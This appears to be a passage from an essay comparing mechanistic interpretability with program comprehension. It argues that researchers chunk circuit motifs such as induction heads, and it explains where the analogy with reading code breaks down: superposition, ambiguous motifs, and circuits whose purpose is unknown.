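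These findings are the best argument for treating motifs as chunks. A diagram of a neural circuit also consists of parts and connections, and a researcher who knows the induction head can replace two attention heads and the link between them with one label. Similarly, the names circuit is easier to understand as three groups of heads, each with one job.

Such labels can also help with a new problem. For example, Merullo and colleagues knew the inhibition heads from the names circuit, so they could predict what adjusting them would do in the colours task. Recognising a counter in an unfamiliar program helps a programmer in a similar way.

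The idea that interpretability researchers chunk circuit motifs as technicians do is an inference, but it would be easy to test. Experienced researchers and beginners could study diagrams of real and randomly rewired neural circuits, then draw them from memory. If researchers chunk motifs, experience should improve recall much more for the real circuits than for the rewired ones.

### Where the analogy weakens

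The technicians had an advantage that readers of neural networks lack, because engineers draw circuits for other people to read, just as programmers write code for other people to read. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Olah, begins with the planning documents and source code that precede a compiled program. Much of the structure the programmer chose can remain even when a compiler removes the names and comments.

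Nobody arranged a trained network's weights for a reader, so rules of discourse do not apply to them. When a program tests for negative numbers, a reader can infer that the programmer thought they might occur, but a connection in a network is not evidence of anyone's intentions. It may be important, or it may remain only because nothing in training favored removing it. Training produces regularities, such as curve detectors and induction heads, but it selects for good outputs, not for circuits that people find easy to follow.

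A network component can also do several jobs. In programs, the rules of discourse discourage giving code a hidden second purpose, and most readers can rely on a variable having one meaning at a time. Li and Subramani point out that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks can use different features within the same attention head or MLP block. A researcher who labels that head after its role in the first task may misread its role in the second, much as a reader would misread a variable called `smallest` that held the largest order.

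A motif's shape is also an unreliable guide to its function. Some feedforward loops strengthen an answer, and others partly suppress one. A line of code such as `x = 0` is ambiguous too, but a programmer can usually resolve the ambiguity by finding the later lines that use `x`. The corresponding step in a network is to interpret the features at each end of the connections, which is the problem Olah considers central.

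Even a correct account of the mechanism leaves out its purpose. Pennington's best readers kept moving between the code and the building whose wiring it planned. Researchers who study the names task can likewise move between the circuit and its task, because they chose the task and already know the right answer. They have much less information about the purpose of an unfamiliar circuit in a model that handles text on all kinds of subjects.

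One feature that Vasson and colleagues examined becomes active in code that keeps the smallest number found so far, which suggests part of a programming plan. It also becomes active in ordinary prose about finding the lowest fares. A researcher who had seen only the code might call it a most-wanted holder, while one who had seen only the prose might think it was about cheap travel.
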